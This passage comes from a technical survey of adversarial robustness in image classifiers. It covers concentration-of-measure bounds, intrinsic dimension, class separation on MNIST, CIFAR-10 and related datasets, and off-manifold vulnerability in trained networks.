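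They prove that the least expansion within these families converges to the true concentration function as T grows, provided that the sample has at least $T^4$ images and the function is continuous in α. The experiments are far from this limit. With T = 40, the value that worked best for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the theorem requires 2.56 million images, but the training set has only 50,000. The proof can be adapted to require only about $T^2$ images, but convergence is then slower. The theorem also applies only to the best set in each family, which the search algorithm may not find.

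For ℓ∞, the algorithm finds dense clusters of images and puts the errors elsewhere, because an error region inside a cluster would quickly cover the whole cluster when expanded. It ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, groups those with the shortest distances into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It then enlarges the boxes by ε and takes everything outside them as the error region. It adjusts the share of images in the clusters until the error region has the required probability. For ℓ2, it places balls around training images one at a time, each time choosing the ball whose expansion adds the fewest images.

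On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Mahloujifar and colleagues' algorithm found a region containing 5.9% of the test images that expanded to 18.1%. An adversarially trained network from 2018 misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53% under attack. When they matched the region to the network's error rate, it grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. They concluded that concentration can't explain the rest of the network's vulnerability. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the gap between the network and the region was much smaller. A network with an error rate of 1.2% misclassified 10.7% of images under attack, and the best region grew from 1.35% to 8.3%. They inferred that this network was close to the intrinsic limit.

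The regions fitted to the training images did not always generalise well to the test images. On SVHN, regions with about 5% of the training images contained almost 9% of the test images. T was also chosen by its results on the test images, which slightly favours the method.

The ℓ2 results are closer to the trivial limit, where a set doesn't grow at all. On MNIST with ε = 3.16, a union of 20 balls grew from 1.0% to 4.2%, while a half-space chosen by Gilmer and colleagues' method grew from 1.2% to 9.7%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.98, the two methods gave almost equal results, with the balls growing from 5.1% to 6.6% and the half-space from 5.3% to 6.5%.

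These CIFAR-10 figures agree with the earlier calculation from the participation ratio, which estimated that the 5% region that expands least would grow to at most 6.3% under an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5. The balls grew from 5.1% to 5.8% at ε = 0.49. At ε = 0.98 they grew to 6.6%, as a half-space would under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 8 in its widest direction. With a total variance of about 192, this corresponds to an effective rank of about 3, which is only a rough guide because the images are not Gaussian and the balls do not form a half-space.

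### Searching among half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces, which grow more slowly than any other set if the data are Gaussian and the perturbations are ℓ2. A half-space contains all the images for which a weighted sum of pixel values, $w\cdot x$, is above some threshold. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε changes the sum most by shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight, which changes the sum by

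$$\epsilon\sum_j |w_j|.$$

Expanding a half-space therefore moves its threshold by exactly this amount, and the search only has to count the images on each side.

If the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the sum of their absolute values is 1 when a single pixel has all the weight and $\sqrt n$ when all pixels have equal weight, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. The best direction has a small sum and a large spread of images along it, but these two goals conflict because the direction in which a collection of photographs varies most usually gives weight to many pixels.

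The algorithm handles the conflict by starting from the principal components of the images. It raises the weights of each component to higher and higher powers, keeping their signs and rescaling them, so that the largest weights dominate and the direction turns towards a single pixel. For each direction, it sets the threshold so that the half-space contains a share α of the images, counts the images in its expansion, and keeps the half-space with the lowest count.

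Prescott and colleagues tested both methods on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the exact answer is known. For α = 5% and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 1, the smallest possible measure of the expanded region is 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.4% and the box method 89.8%. For α = 50%, the half-space method gave 84.18% against a true value of 84.13%, while every region from the box method covered all the samples once expanded. The test favours half-spaces, which are optimal for this distribution, but it also shows that the box method can greatly overestimate concentration.

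Each cell of the table shows the share of test images in the region before and after expansion. Neither method used these images in its search.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ perturbation | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) | Lower bound on intrinsic robustness from half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% to 3.64% | 1.22% to 1.35% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.11% to 5.89% | 1.24% to 1.52% | 98.5% |
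| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% to 7.24% | 1.25% to 1.75% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% to 9.92% | 1.27% to 1.98% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% to 8.13% | 5.14% to 5.28% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.05% to 13.66% | 5.22% to 5.68% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% to 18.13% | 5.22% to 6.28% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% to 28.83% | 5.19% to 7.34% | 92.7% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lower bound on intrinsic robustness rises from about 82% to 93.7%. Intrinsic robustness at a 5% error rate can't exceed 95%, because expanding a region never reduces its probability, so the true value lies between 93.7% and 95%, apart from a sampling error of about 0.1 points. Half-spaces may not be the best sets for photographs, but a better family could raise the lower bound by only a little more than one point.

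The MNIST results also contradict the earlier inference that the adversarially trained network was close to the limit. At ε = 0.3, a half-space containing 1.25% of the images expands to contain only 1.75%, whereas the network, which misclassifies 1.2% of unaltered images, fails on 10.7%.

The variation in a single pixel can explain why the CIFAR-10 region grows so little. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a shift of 8/255 is an eighth of a standard deviation. If the brightness of one pixel followed a Gaussian distribution, the set of images in the brightest 5% at that pixel would grow to 6.4%, almost the same as the measured 6.28%. For any distribution of photographs whose individual pixels vary this much, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is too small to make every set grow much, whatever the dimension of the data manifold.

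### Estimates from image generators

An estimate of how smooth an image generator is gives a lower bound on the concentration function and an upper bound on intrinsic robustness, because the smoother the generator, the more every set of its images must grow when expanded by a given distance. These bounds hold for the images the generator produces, and for real images only to the extent that the generator reproduces their distribution.

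Fawzi and colleagues obtained their limits of 0.36 of the typical norm for SVHN and 0.10 for CIFAR-10 in this way. They estimated smoothness by drawing 100 latent vectors and using gradient ascent to find the most different image within a given latent distance of each. Gradient ascent can miss the true maximum, which would make the generator seem smoother than it is and the limit too low. But the method assumes that the attacker always moves in the direction that changes the image most, which makes the limit loose.

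Measuring robustness in the latent space, where smoothness plays no part, shows how much is lost through this assumption. The theorem's limit there is 0.016 of the typical length of a latent vector. The networks changed their labels at 0.006 to 0.007 for SVHN and 0.0025 to 0.0036 for CIFAR-10, so the limit is 2.4 to 6.4 times the measured robustness. In pixel space, for perturbations that stay within the generator's range, the limit is about 11 times the measured robustness for SVHN and 12 to 21 times for CIFAR-10. When attackers may change the pixels freely, even the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network failed at 0.002, a fiftieth of the pixel-space limit.

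In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to tighten the limit on robustness with conditional generators, which use a separate map from latent vectors to images for each class. A single smooth generator must pass continuously between classes, so it has to stretch distances strongly somewhere. On MNIST, they estimated a Lipschitz constant of 27 for a generator without classes and 7.8 to 10.3 for the separate maps for digits 0 to 4. With a constant of 27, Fawzi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee for ℓ2 perturbations below 3.0.

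Their MNIST generator has 100 latent variables. For photographs, they used BigGAN, which has 120 latent variables, to generate images from ten ImageNet classes that correspond to the CIFAR-10 classes, and shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. The estimated constants for five of these classes ranged from 10.4 to 14.5. They then trained networks on the generated images, so that the limit applies to the same distribution the networks were trained on.

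| Generated dataset | ℓ2 perturbation | Upper bound on intrinsic robustness | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error rate at least 1.5% | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, error rate at least 1.5% | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST, error rate at least 1.5% | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, error rate at least 15% | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, error rate at least 15% | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
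| Ten ImageNet classes, error rate at least 15% | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

With no perturbation the limits would be 98.5% and 85%, so an ℓ2 perturbation of 3 lowers them by only 1.3 and 5 points, far less than the networks lose. As in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, the latent dimension doesn't appear in the formula.

Two features of the calculation make these limits stricter than they should be for classifiers in general. The published figures match the version of the theorem that requires an error rate of at least 1.5% or 15% in every class. A classifier whose errors all fall in one or two classes could be more robust than the limits allow. The estimates of the Lipschitz constant are also too low, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and a larger constant would raise the limits. The team drew 2,000 random neighbours of each latent vector and took the largest ratio of image change to latent change.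 In 100 dimensions, random directions rarely come close to the direction the generator stretches most. If it stretched only along a single direction, the best of 2,000 random directions would typically give only about 35% of the true constant.

For MNIST, the two kinds of estimate can be combined at an ℓ2 perturbation of 3.16. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a union of balls which shows that the least expansion of a set with 1% of the probability is at most about 4.2%. The limits in the table imply a Lipschitz constant of about 11, and with that value the general version of Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound of 1.5% on the least expansion. Intrinsic robustness at this error rate would then be between about 95.8% and 98.5%, even though the perturbation has a third of the norm of a typical digit. The upper figure depends on the accuracy of the generator and the estimated constant,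 but intrinsic robustness can't exceed 99% in any case.

Zhang and colleagues also obtained a lower bound on intrinsic robustness by attacking their trained networks with perturbations that stay on the generator's manifold. Errors off the manifold have probability zero, so a hypothetical classifier that made only a network's on-manifold errors would have the same error rate. Its robustness would equal the network's robustness to on-manifold perturbations. This was much higher than the networks' ordinary robustness, and for the ImageNet classes it was close to the theoretical limit. The bound could be too high, because an attack that misses on-manifold adversarial examples makes the network look more robust than it is.

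### How far trained networks fall short

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Its main test for CIFAR-10 uses ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the same limit as in the concentration studies. A network from 2019 correctly classified 59.5% of images under attack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists only three networks, which scored 66.1% (2021), 70.7% (2023) and 71.1% (2023), so later ones may score higher.

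The best of these networks falls at least 22 points short of the 93.7% lower bound on intrinsic robustness, and the true gap may be larger because an attack can miss adversarial examples. The comparison assumes an error rate of 5% on unaltered images, and robust networks often make more errors than that. But the growth that Prescott and colleagues measured corresponds to a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations in a Gaussian, which would raise an error rate of 15% to about 17%. The limit on robustness would then still be around 83%.

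Concentration of the image distribution therefore doesn't force networks to fail on 29% of CIFAR-10 images at this budget. This finding applies to the distribution CIFAR-10 is drawn from and doesn't depend on any estimate of intrinsic dimension, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a network with 93.7% robustness. The classifier in the calculation is wrong inside a half-space by construction and right everywhere else because it uses the true labels. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether a learning algorithm could produce such a classifier.

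*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) argues that the limit is unrealistically high because the concentration function ignores the labels. Shuffling the labels of all the images would change the classification task completely but leave the concentration function the same. The paper illustrates the problem with two Gaussian classes of equal width, one on either side of a flat boundary. The set that grows least is a half-space at the end of one class farthest from the boundary. A classifier with this error region would get the easiest images wrong, whereas real classifiers tend to make their errors near the boundary.

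To find a more realistic limit, they restrict the search to regions where people disagree about the labels. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

$$1-p_{\text{assigned}}+p_{\text{other}},$$

where $p_{\text{assigned}}$ is the share of people who choose the image's official label and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share who choose the most popular alternative. If eight out of ten people call a picture a cat, its official label, and two call it a dog, the uncertainty is 0.4. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same different label. They take the shares from CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that many people gave to the CIFAR-10 test images.

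The images that leading networks misclassify have much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen sets of images. When Zhang and Evans require the error region to have similarly high uncertainty, their estimate of intrinsic robustness falls well below Prescott and colleagues' figure. The lower estimate explains more of the networks' failure, but it applies only to classifiers whose errors fall on ambiguous images about as often as existing networks' errors do.

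## Does low-dimensional data make a robust classifier possible?

Low intrinsic dimension can keep an impossibility theorem from ruling out a robust classifier, but that doesn't make one possible. Proving that a robust classifier exists requires describing it, at least in principle, and showing that small perturbations rarely change its predictions.

Pal and colleagues count a classifier as robust on an image if it gives the image's label to every point within ε of that image. The robust risk is the share of images on which the classifier fails this test.

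### Why at least one class has to be localized

Pal and colleagues scale the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in pixel space, far enough from its edge that perturbations stay inside. Their first theorem says that if some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ, then for at least one class k there is a set S that contains a share of at least 1 − δ of the class and has

$$\text{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\epsilon},$$

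where C is the volume of the region A that the classifier labels k.

To prove this, let S be the core of A, meaning the points of A that lie at least ε from its boundary. An image of class k passes the test only if it lies in the core. Expanding the core by ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which limits how little the volume of a set can grow when it expands, then gives

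$$\text{Vol}(A)^{1/n}\ \ge\ \text{Vol}(S)^{1/n}+\epsilon\,\text{Vol}(B)^{1/n},$$

where B is the whole ball. Since B is at least as large as A, the volume of S is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$ times that of A, which is less than $e^{-n\epsilon}$ times. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the core has less than one part in 10¹³ of the region's volume.

Data on a surface with fewer dimensions than pixel space have no volume, so they meet this condition for every ε. The image classes whose volumes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured are also extremely localized. The condition is a weak constraint on the data if the classifier gives nearly everything the same label. For example, if 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust risk of 5%, however the pictures are distributed.

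In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) prove a similar theorem for attackers who change a few pixel values by any amount. If an image has n values and the attacker changes ε of them, the volume of S is at most $e^{-\epsilon^2/n}$ times a constant that is never below 1. They infer that ImageNet must be localized, because people still recognize a picture after a few pixels have changed. The theorem is too weak to support that inference, because an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and the exponential stays close to 1 until ε approaches $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$.

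### Localization without separation

Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes may occupy the same small set. If someone assigned handwritten digits to two classes at random, both classes would be as localized as the digits themselves, but no classifier could do better than chance.

A robust classifier can be impossible even when a perfectly accurate one exists. Suppose that two equally common classes are each spread evenly along one of two parallel line segments, 0.001 apart. The data have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and no volume, and a flat boundary between the segments separates the classes without error. But the midpoint between two directly opposite images is only 0.0005 from each, so whichever label a classifier gives it, at least one of the two images has an adversarial example. Every classifier therefore fails on at least half of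 the images at ε = 0.0005.

The second theorem of Pal and colleagues adds the missing condition, which is that the classes are mostly separated. Suppose each class k has a set $S_k$ containing all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier with a robust risk of at most δ + γ.

The classifier gives label k to every point that lies within ε of $S_k$ but not within ε of any other class's set. All remaining points get an arbitrary label. If an image in $S_k$ is more than 2ε from the other sets, then after a perturbation of size ε it is still within ε of $S_k$ and more than ε from the others, so it keeps its label. This argument covers all but a fraction of at most δ + γ of each class.

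The proof uses only the distances between the classes, not the volume of the sets or the dimension of the data. Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might reduce the required distance from 2ε to ε, but the parallel lines are a counterexample. At ε = 0.0006, the lines are more than ε apart, yet every classifier fails on half of the images.

Robustness also does not require low-dimensional data. In one of their examples, pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the two classes fill thin slabs around two perpendicular flat surfaces, each with n − 1 dimensions. The slabs cross, but few images lie near the crossing. The robust risk is at most 2ε plus half the thickness of the slabs, so for very thin slabs and ε = 0.01 it is at most about 2%.

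In another example, concentration of measure helps the classifier. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a pole of a 100-dimensional unit sphere, with distances from the pole spread evenly, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The density of the first class is infinite at the pole, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for it. Pal and colleagues put the boundary at the edge of the small cap, where a perturbation of 0.1 fools the classifier on the whole first class. Moving the boundary to 0.785 from the pole, halfway to the equator, reduces failures at ε = 0.5 to about 0.1% of all images, because nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator.

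### A classifier for data near flat subspaces

These theorems don't provide a usable classifier for images, because nobody knows the sets $S_k$. Pal and colleagues therefore consider a special case in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional linear subspace, a flat surface through the origin. A new picture of a 7 should then be close to a weighted sum of a few training pictures of 7s. To find the weights $c_i$ of the training images $s_i$ for an input x, they minimize

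$$\sum_i |c_i|+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big\|x-\sum_i c_i s_i\Big\|_2^2.$$

The first term favours sums that use few images, the second penalizes a poor match, and λ sets the balance between them.

The same problem has a geometric form. Each training image defines two walls, the points d where $s_i\cdot d$ equals 1 or −1, and together the walls enclose a polyhedron. Solving the problem amounts to finding the point of the polyhedron nearest to λx. The classifier returns the most common label among the training images whose walls touch that point.

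The nearest point usually lies on a face of the polyhedron. If an attacker moves the input straight outwards from the face, the nearest point doesn't change. If the movement also slides the nearest point along the face, the point still touches the same walls until it reaches an edge. The label stays the same throughout this region, which extends outwards without limit, so the classifier can tolerate some very large perturbations.

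On MNIST, Pal and colleagues scaled the images to length 1 and used 10,000 training digits. The new classifier got about 97% of test digits right. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of an ordinary network over noisy copies of the input and uses the size of the majority to certify an ℓ2 distance within which the prediction cannot change. Smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the rate of random guessing, at a distance of about 0.06. When attackers could move images only within the regions certified for the new classifier, the smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10% at a distance of about 0.4, while the new classifier kept its accuracy.

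This comparison favours the new classifier, because it cannot change its answer inside its own certified regions. Smoothing also used only 100 noisy copies per image. At the required confidence of 99.9%, 100 unanimous votes certify a distance of 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, whereas 100,000 would certify 3.8. Pal and colleagues present the two methods as complementary. Finding the new classifier's exact ℓ2 radius takes too much computation in high dimensions, and classifying one image took 11.7 seconds on one processor.

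The assumption of flat subspaces is also doubtful for photographs, because their data manifold is curved. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to neural network features instead of pixels, and left open whether small pixel changes can disturb those features.

### Classifying the nearest point of the manifold

Fawzi and colleagues give a construction that also works for curved manifolds. It turns any classifier f into a new one that finds the point on the data manifold nearest to the input and returns f's label for that point. The new classifier agrees with f on the manifold, so it has the same accuracy there.

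Let r be the on-manifold robustness of f at an image x, the distance from x to the nearest point on the manifold with a different label. Suppose that an attacker moves x to a point x′, on or off the manifold, and the new classifier changes its answer. Let m be the point on the manifold nearest to x′. Because x is itself on the manifold, m is at least as close to x′ as x is. By the triangle inequality,

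$$\|x-m\|\ \le\ \|x-x'\|+\|x'-m\|\ \le\ 2\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Since m has a different label from x, it lies at least r away from x, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least r/2.

The argument does not depend on n or d, so directions that leave the manifold need not make a classifier more than twice as vulnerable. On a flat manifold, moving each input to the nearest point on the manifold never increases ℓ2 distances, so the new classifier keeps the full robustness r.

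In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fawzi and colleagues, perturbations of 0.02% of the typical norm fooled an ordinary network on a quarter of the images. Perturbations that stayed on the generator's manifold had to be about 30 times larger, at 0.59%. The nearest-point method would raise the 0.02% to at least 0.3%, a 15-fold improvement but still far below the common budget of 8/255, which is more than 5% of the typical norm. A robust classifier also needs high on-manifold robustness, which this method doesn't provide.

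Finding the nearest point is hard. For an image generator, it means searching for the latent vector whose image is closest to the input, and gradient descent can stop at a point that is not the nearest. If the point it returns is up to c times as far away as the nearest one, the same proof guarantees only r/(1 + c), or a third of r for c = 2. If there is no limit on how far away the returned point can be, the proof gives no guarantee. An exhaustive search avoids this, but the number of points to check grows exponentially with d. Fawzi and colleagues don't estimate the computation required, though they note that the new classifier may be more complicated than f.

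Real photographs also don't lie exactly on a generator's manifold. If a photograph is a distance t from it, the guarantee drops to r/2 − t, where r is now measured at the nearest generated picture. For the CIFAR-10 network above, the theorem guarantees nothing for a photograph unless the generator reproduces it with an average error of less than half a brightness step, on a scale of 256 levels.

### The measured distances between classes

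Both constructions need the classes to lie far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They call classes r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation smaller than r, because the altered image stays within r of its own class and more than r from the others.

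The distances in the table use the ℓ∞ norm. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, here at 64 by 64 pixels. The last column is half the smaller of the two distances.

| Dataset | Usual perturbation | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Perturbation that the distances allow |
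|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The distances allow perturbations 1.5 to 18 times the usual size. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. On MNIST, the limit also allows the perturbation of 0.3 used in many studies, but not 0.4.

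*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites these measurements as evidence against some researchers' claim that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images from different classes are also typically well separated in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, including when distance is measured between neural network features. Distances between features are weak evidence about adversarial robustness, however, because a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way.

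### Finite samples

The theorem requires separation between all possible images of different classes, but Yang and colleagues could measure it only for the images in the datasets. They acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because they found none in the test sets.

But close pairs would be rare even if the classes weren't separated. Suppose the ten classes of CIFAR-10 overlapped completely and filled a 26-dimensional ball of radius R evenly. The 50,000 training images form about 1.1 billion pairs from different classes, and the chance that a random pair is closer than s is about $(s/R)^{26}$. The closest pair would therefore be about 0.45R apart. For MNIST, with 13 dimensions, the distance would be about 0.2R. The measured gaps between classes are evidence of separation only if they are clearly larger than the gaps between images of the same class.

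Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test images themselves. Under attack, these networks correctly classified 99.98% of the test images for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. Standard networks can therefore represent a function that is robust around those images, but they might also be able to do this with randomly assigned labels. Networks trained by the same method without the test images correctly classified 98.5% on MNIST, 51.4% on SVHN and 41.8% on CIFAR-10 under attack.

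A better reason to expect separation is that people's judgements are stable. Pal and colleagues argue that a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to make people see a cat, so the sets of clear dogs and clear cats must be some distance apart. This argument covers pictures that nobody has taken yet, but it leaves out ambiguous ones and doesn't show how large the distance is. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether classes of real images are both localized and separated.

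### Learning a classifier that exists

Even if the classes are separated, someone still has to find the classifier. The nearest-class rule needs to know every possible image of each class, and a real system has only a sample. Suppose the system assigns each input to the class of the nearest training image, and that every possible image has a training image of its own class within distance t. A perturbation of size ε then leaves the input within ε + t of its own class and at least 2r − ε from the others, so the system is robust if

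$$t<2(r-\epsilon).$$

Low intrinsic dimension helps because the number of training images needed grows roughly as $(R/t)^d$, not $(R/t)^n$. But CIFAR-10 would still need about 10²⁶ images if t were a tenth of R.

A method that makes better use of the structure of images might need far fewer training examples, but the existence theorems don't provide one. Pal and colleagues say their results give no general algorithm for constructing a robust classifier, so the results are compatible with proofs that finding one can be computationally hard. Yang and colleagues cite an artificial problem in which finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

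## Does the gap between intrinsic and pixel dimension cause vulnerability of its own?

Low intrinsic dimension weakens the proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable, but another line of work treats it as a cause of adversarial examples. The codimension of a dataset is n − d, the number of directions in pixel space that lead off the data manifold. If CIFAR-10 has 26 dimensions, its codimension is 3,046. The training images lie on or near the manifold, so a network learns almost nothing from them about how to label points off it. The network's decision boundary could therefore pass very close to the data in those 3,046 directions without causing errors on ordinary images.

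Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, call an on-manifold attack natural because it would also mislead a person, and an off-manifold attack unnatural because it misleads only the network. In one of their examples, small changes to the background pixels of a handwritten 5 make a network classify it as a 3. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), several earlier papers had found that adversarial examples leave the manifold, and one of them classed the on-manifold ones as generalization errors, the ordinary mistakes a network makes on new data.

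### Balls around the training images

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that each class lies on its own d-dimensional manifold. A robust classifier has to be right on the whole tube of points within ε of the manifold, and this tube has n dimensions even if the manifold has only one or two. Adversarial training, in their idealized version, makes the classifier right only inside balls of radius ε around the N training images. They prove that these balls fill at most a share

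$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\Gamma\left(\frac{n-d}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac n2+1\right)}\cdot\frac{N\epsilon^d}{\text{Vol}(M)}$$

of the tube, where Vol(M) is the d-dimensional volume of the manifold and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The result requires ε to be small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself. For large codimension the first factor is roughly $(2\pi/(n-d))^{d/2}$, so the covered share shrinks towards zero as pixels are added.

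They tested this on two parallel square sheets, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with one class on each. They placed 450 training points on a grid so every point on the sheets was within about 1 unit of a training point. With ε = 1 and a codimension of 500, the formula limits the covered share to 0.7%. Networks trained against attacks of size 1 still had adversarial examples at smaller sizes, and these became easier to find as the codimension grew.

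The balls can cover a small share of the tube and still contain every point fairly close to the data, because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies near its outer edge. If every point of a flat sheet is within δ of a training point, then by Pythagoras the balls of radius 1 around the training points contain the whole tube of radius $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$, whatever the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also used a denser grid of 6,498 points, with δ = 0.25. The formula gives a covered share of at most 10%, but the balls contain every point within 0.97 of the sheets. A network that classified every point in the balls correctly would withstand any perturbation up to that size. The denser grid made the trained networks more robust, but they remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with far fewer points. Their remaining failures must therefore come mostly from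 errors inside the balls that adversarial training did not remove.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, shows that codimension alone doesn't force vulnerability. On the flat sheets it withstands any perturbation up to $1-\delta^2/4$, or 0.75 for δ = 1, in a space of any dimension. Moving straight off a sheet adds the same amount to the squared distance to each of its training points, so the closest one stays the closest until the perturbed point nears the other sheet. Idealized adversarial training needs more training points for the same robustness, by a factor that depends on the intrinsic dimension d and not on the codimension. The factor is at least $2^{d/2}$, which is about 90 for d = 13 and 8,000 for d = 26.

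In another experiment the classes were two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, in a plane inside a larger space. The robustness of ordinary networks fell steadily as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell increased the codimension from 1 to 500, even with 1,000 training points on each circle. Most attacks on these networks pointed away from the circles, with 88% of perturbations within 10 degrees of a direction perpendicular to the circle at codimension 1, 96% at 100 and 93% at 500.

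These angles are weaker evidence than the fall in robustness. A circle has only one direction along it, so a random direction would be within 10 degrees of perpendicular to it about 92% of the time at codimension 100, and almost always at codimension 500. At codimension 1, chance doesn't explain the alignment, but the perpendicular direction there leads straight to the other circle, so a perpendicular attack can be moving toward the other class.

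### Weights that training never changes

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows how a specific training method leaves a network vulnerable off the manifold. The paper assumes that the data lie exactly on a d-dimensional linear subspace. The network has m hidden neurons. Neuron i outputs $w_i\cdot x$ if this is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds up these outputs with fixed factors of $\pm1/\sqrt m$. The sign of the sum is the label. Gradient descent changes only the $w_i$, which start at random values with variance 1/n, a standard choice.

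Each training step adds multiples of training images to the weights. The images have no component off the subspace, so the off-subspace part of every $w_i$ keeps its random starting value throughout training. An attacker can use these leftover weights. If k neurons are active at an input x, the gradient of the output in the off-subspace directions is a sum of k random vectors. With a probability of at least $1-e^{-(n-d)/16}$, its length is at least

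$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{n-d}{n}}.$$

A large gradient doesn't prove that a small perturbation changes the label, because the output may level off. A second theorem supplies the proof for networks with few neurons compared with the codimension. Let N(x) be the output and k′ the number of active neurons that push against the current label. Then, with high probability, an off-subspace perturbation with a length of at most

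$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-d}}$$

flips the label. Its direction is the same for all inputs up to sign, so it is a universal adversarial perturbation. Melamed and colleagues argue that training practically stops once the outputs closest to zero reach the order of $\log^2 n$. If each pixel value is of order 1, images have a length of about $\sqrt n$, so the perturbation becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the image as n grows.

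The codimension has little effect on this bound. Reducing d from half of n to almost zero shortens the guaranteed perturbation by only 29%. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 lies in 216 linear directions, for which $\sqrt{n/(n-d)}$ is 1.04, close to its minimum of 1. The perturbation becomes a smaller fraction of the image's length as n grows because the images get longer.

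The constants are also too large for small images. If the output is 1 and a quarter of the neurons are active and push the output away from the label, the bound for CIFAR-10 is 47, while an image has a length of about 55 in this scaling. For ImageNet, the bound would be 45 and the image length 388. The proof also needs a codimension of at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2n)$, which for CIFAR-10 allows at most 8 hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a technical limitation of their proof.

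Their experiments are more convincing than the constants. They trained three-layer networks on two datasets with 784 pixel values, one made of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere and the other of MNIST digits flattened onto 32 linear directions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to off-subspace and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. Since the data stayed the same, the extra vulnerability came from the starting weights. Their theory also predicts that penalizing large weights helps, since the penalty shrinks the leftover part at every step.

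### When training runs to convergence

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights matter only because training stops early. If training continues in this kind of network, the trained part of the weights keeps growing until the frozen part is negligible. They therefore look for a different source of off-manifold vulnerability in networks that have converged.

In their model, the data form k clusters labeled +1 or −1. Each cluster has a d-dimensional signal of length about $\sqrt d$, and the signals of different clusters are nearly orthogonal. A rotation places the signals in n-dimensional space, and each cluster then gets its own random shift, with variance τ² in each of the n coordinates. Because the shifts take the clusters off a common subspace, the network learns something about the off-manifold directions during training. Haldar and colleagues call the resulting weights volatile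 biases because, on ordinary data, these weights only add a constant to each neuron's input.

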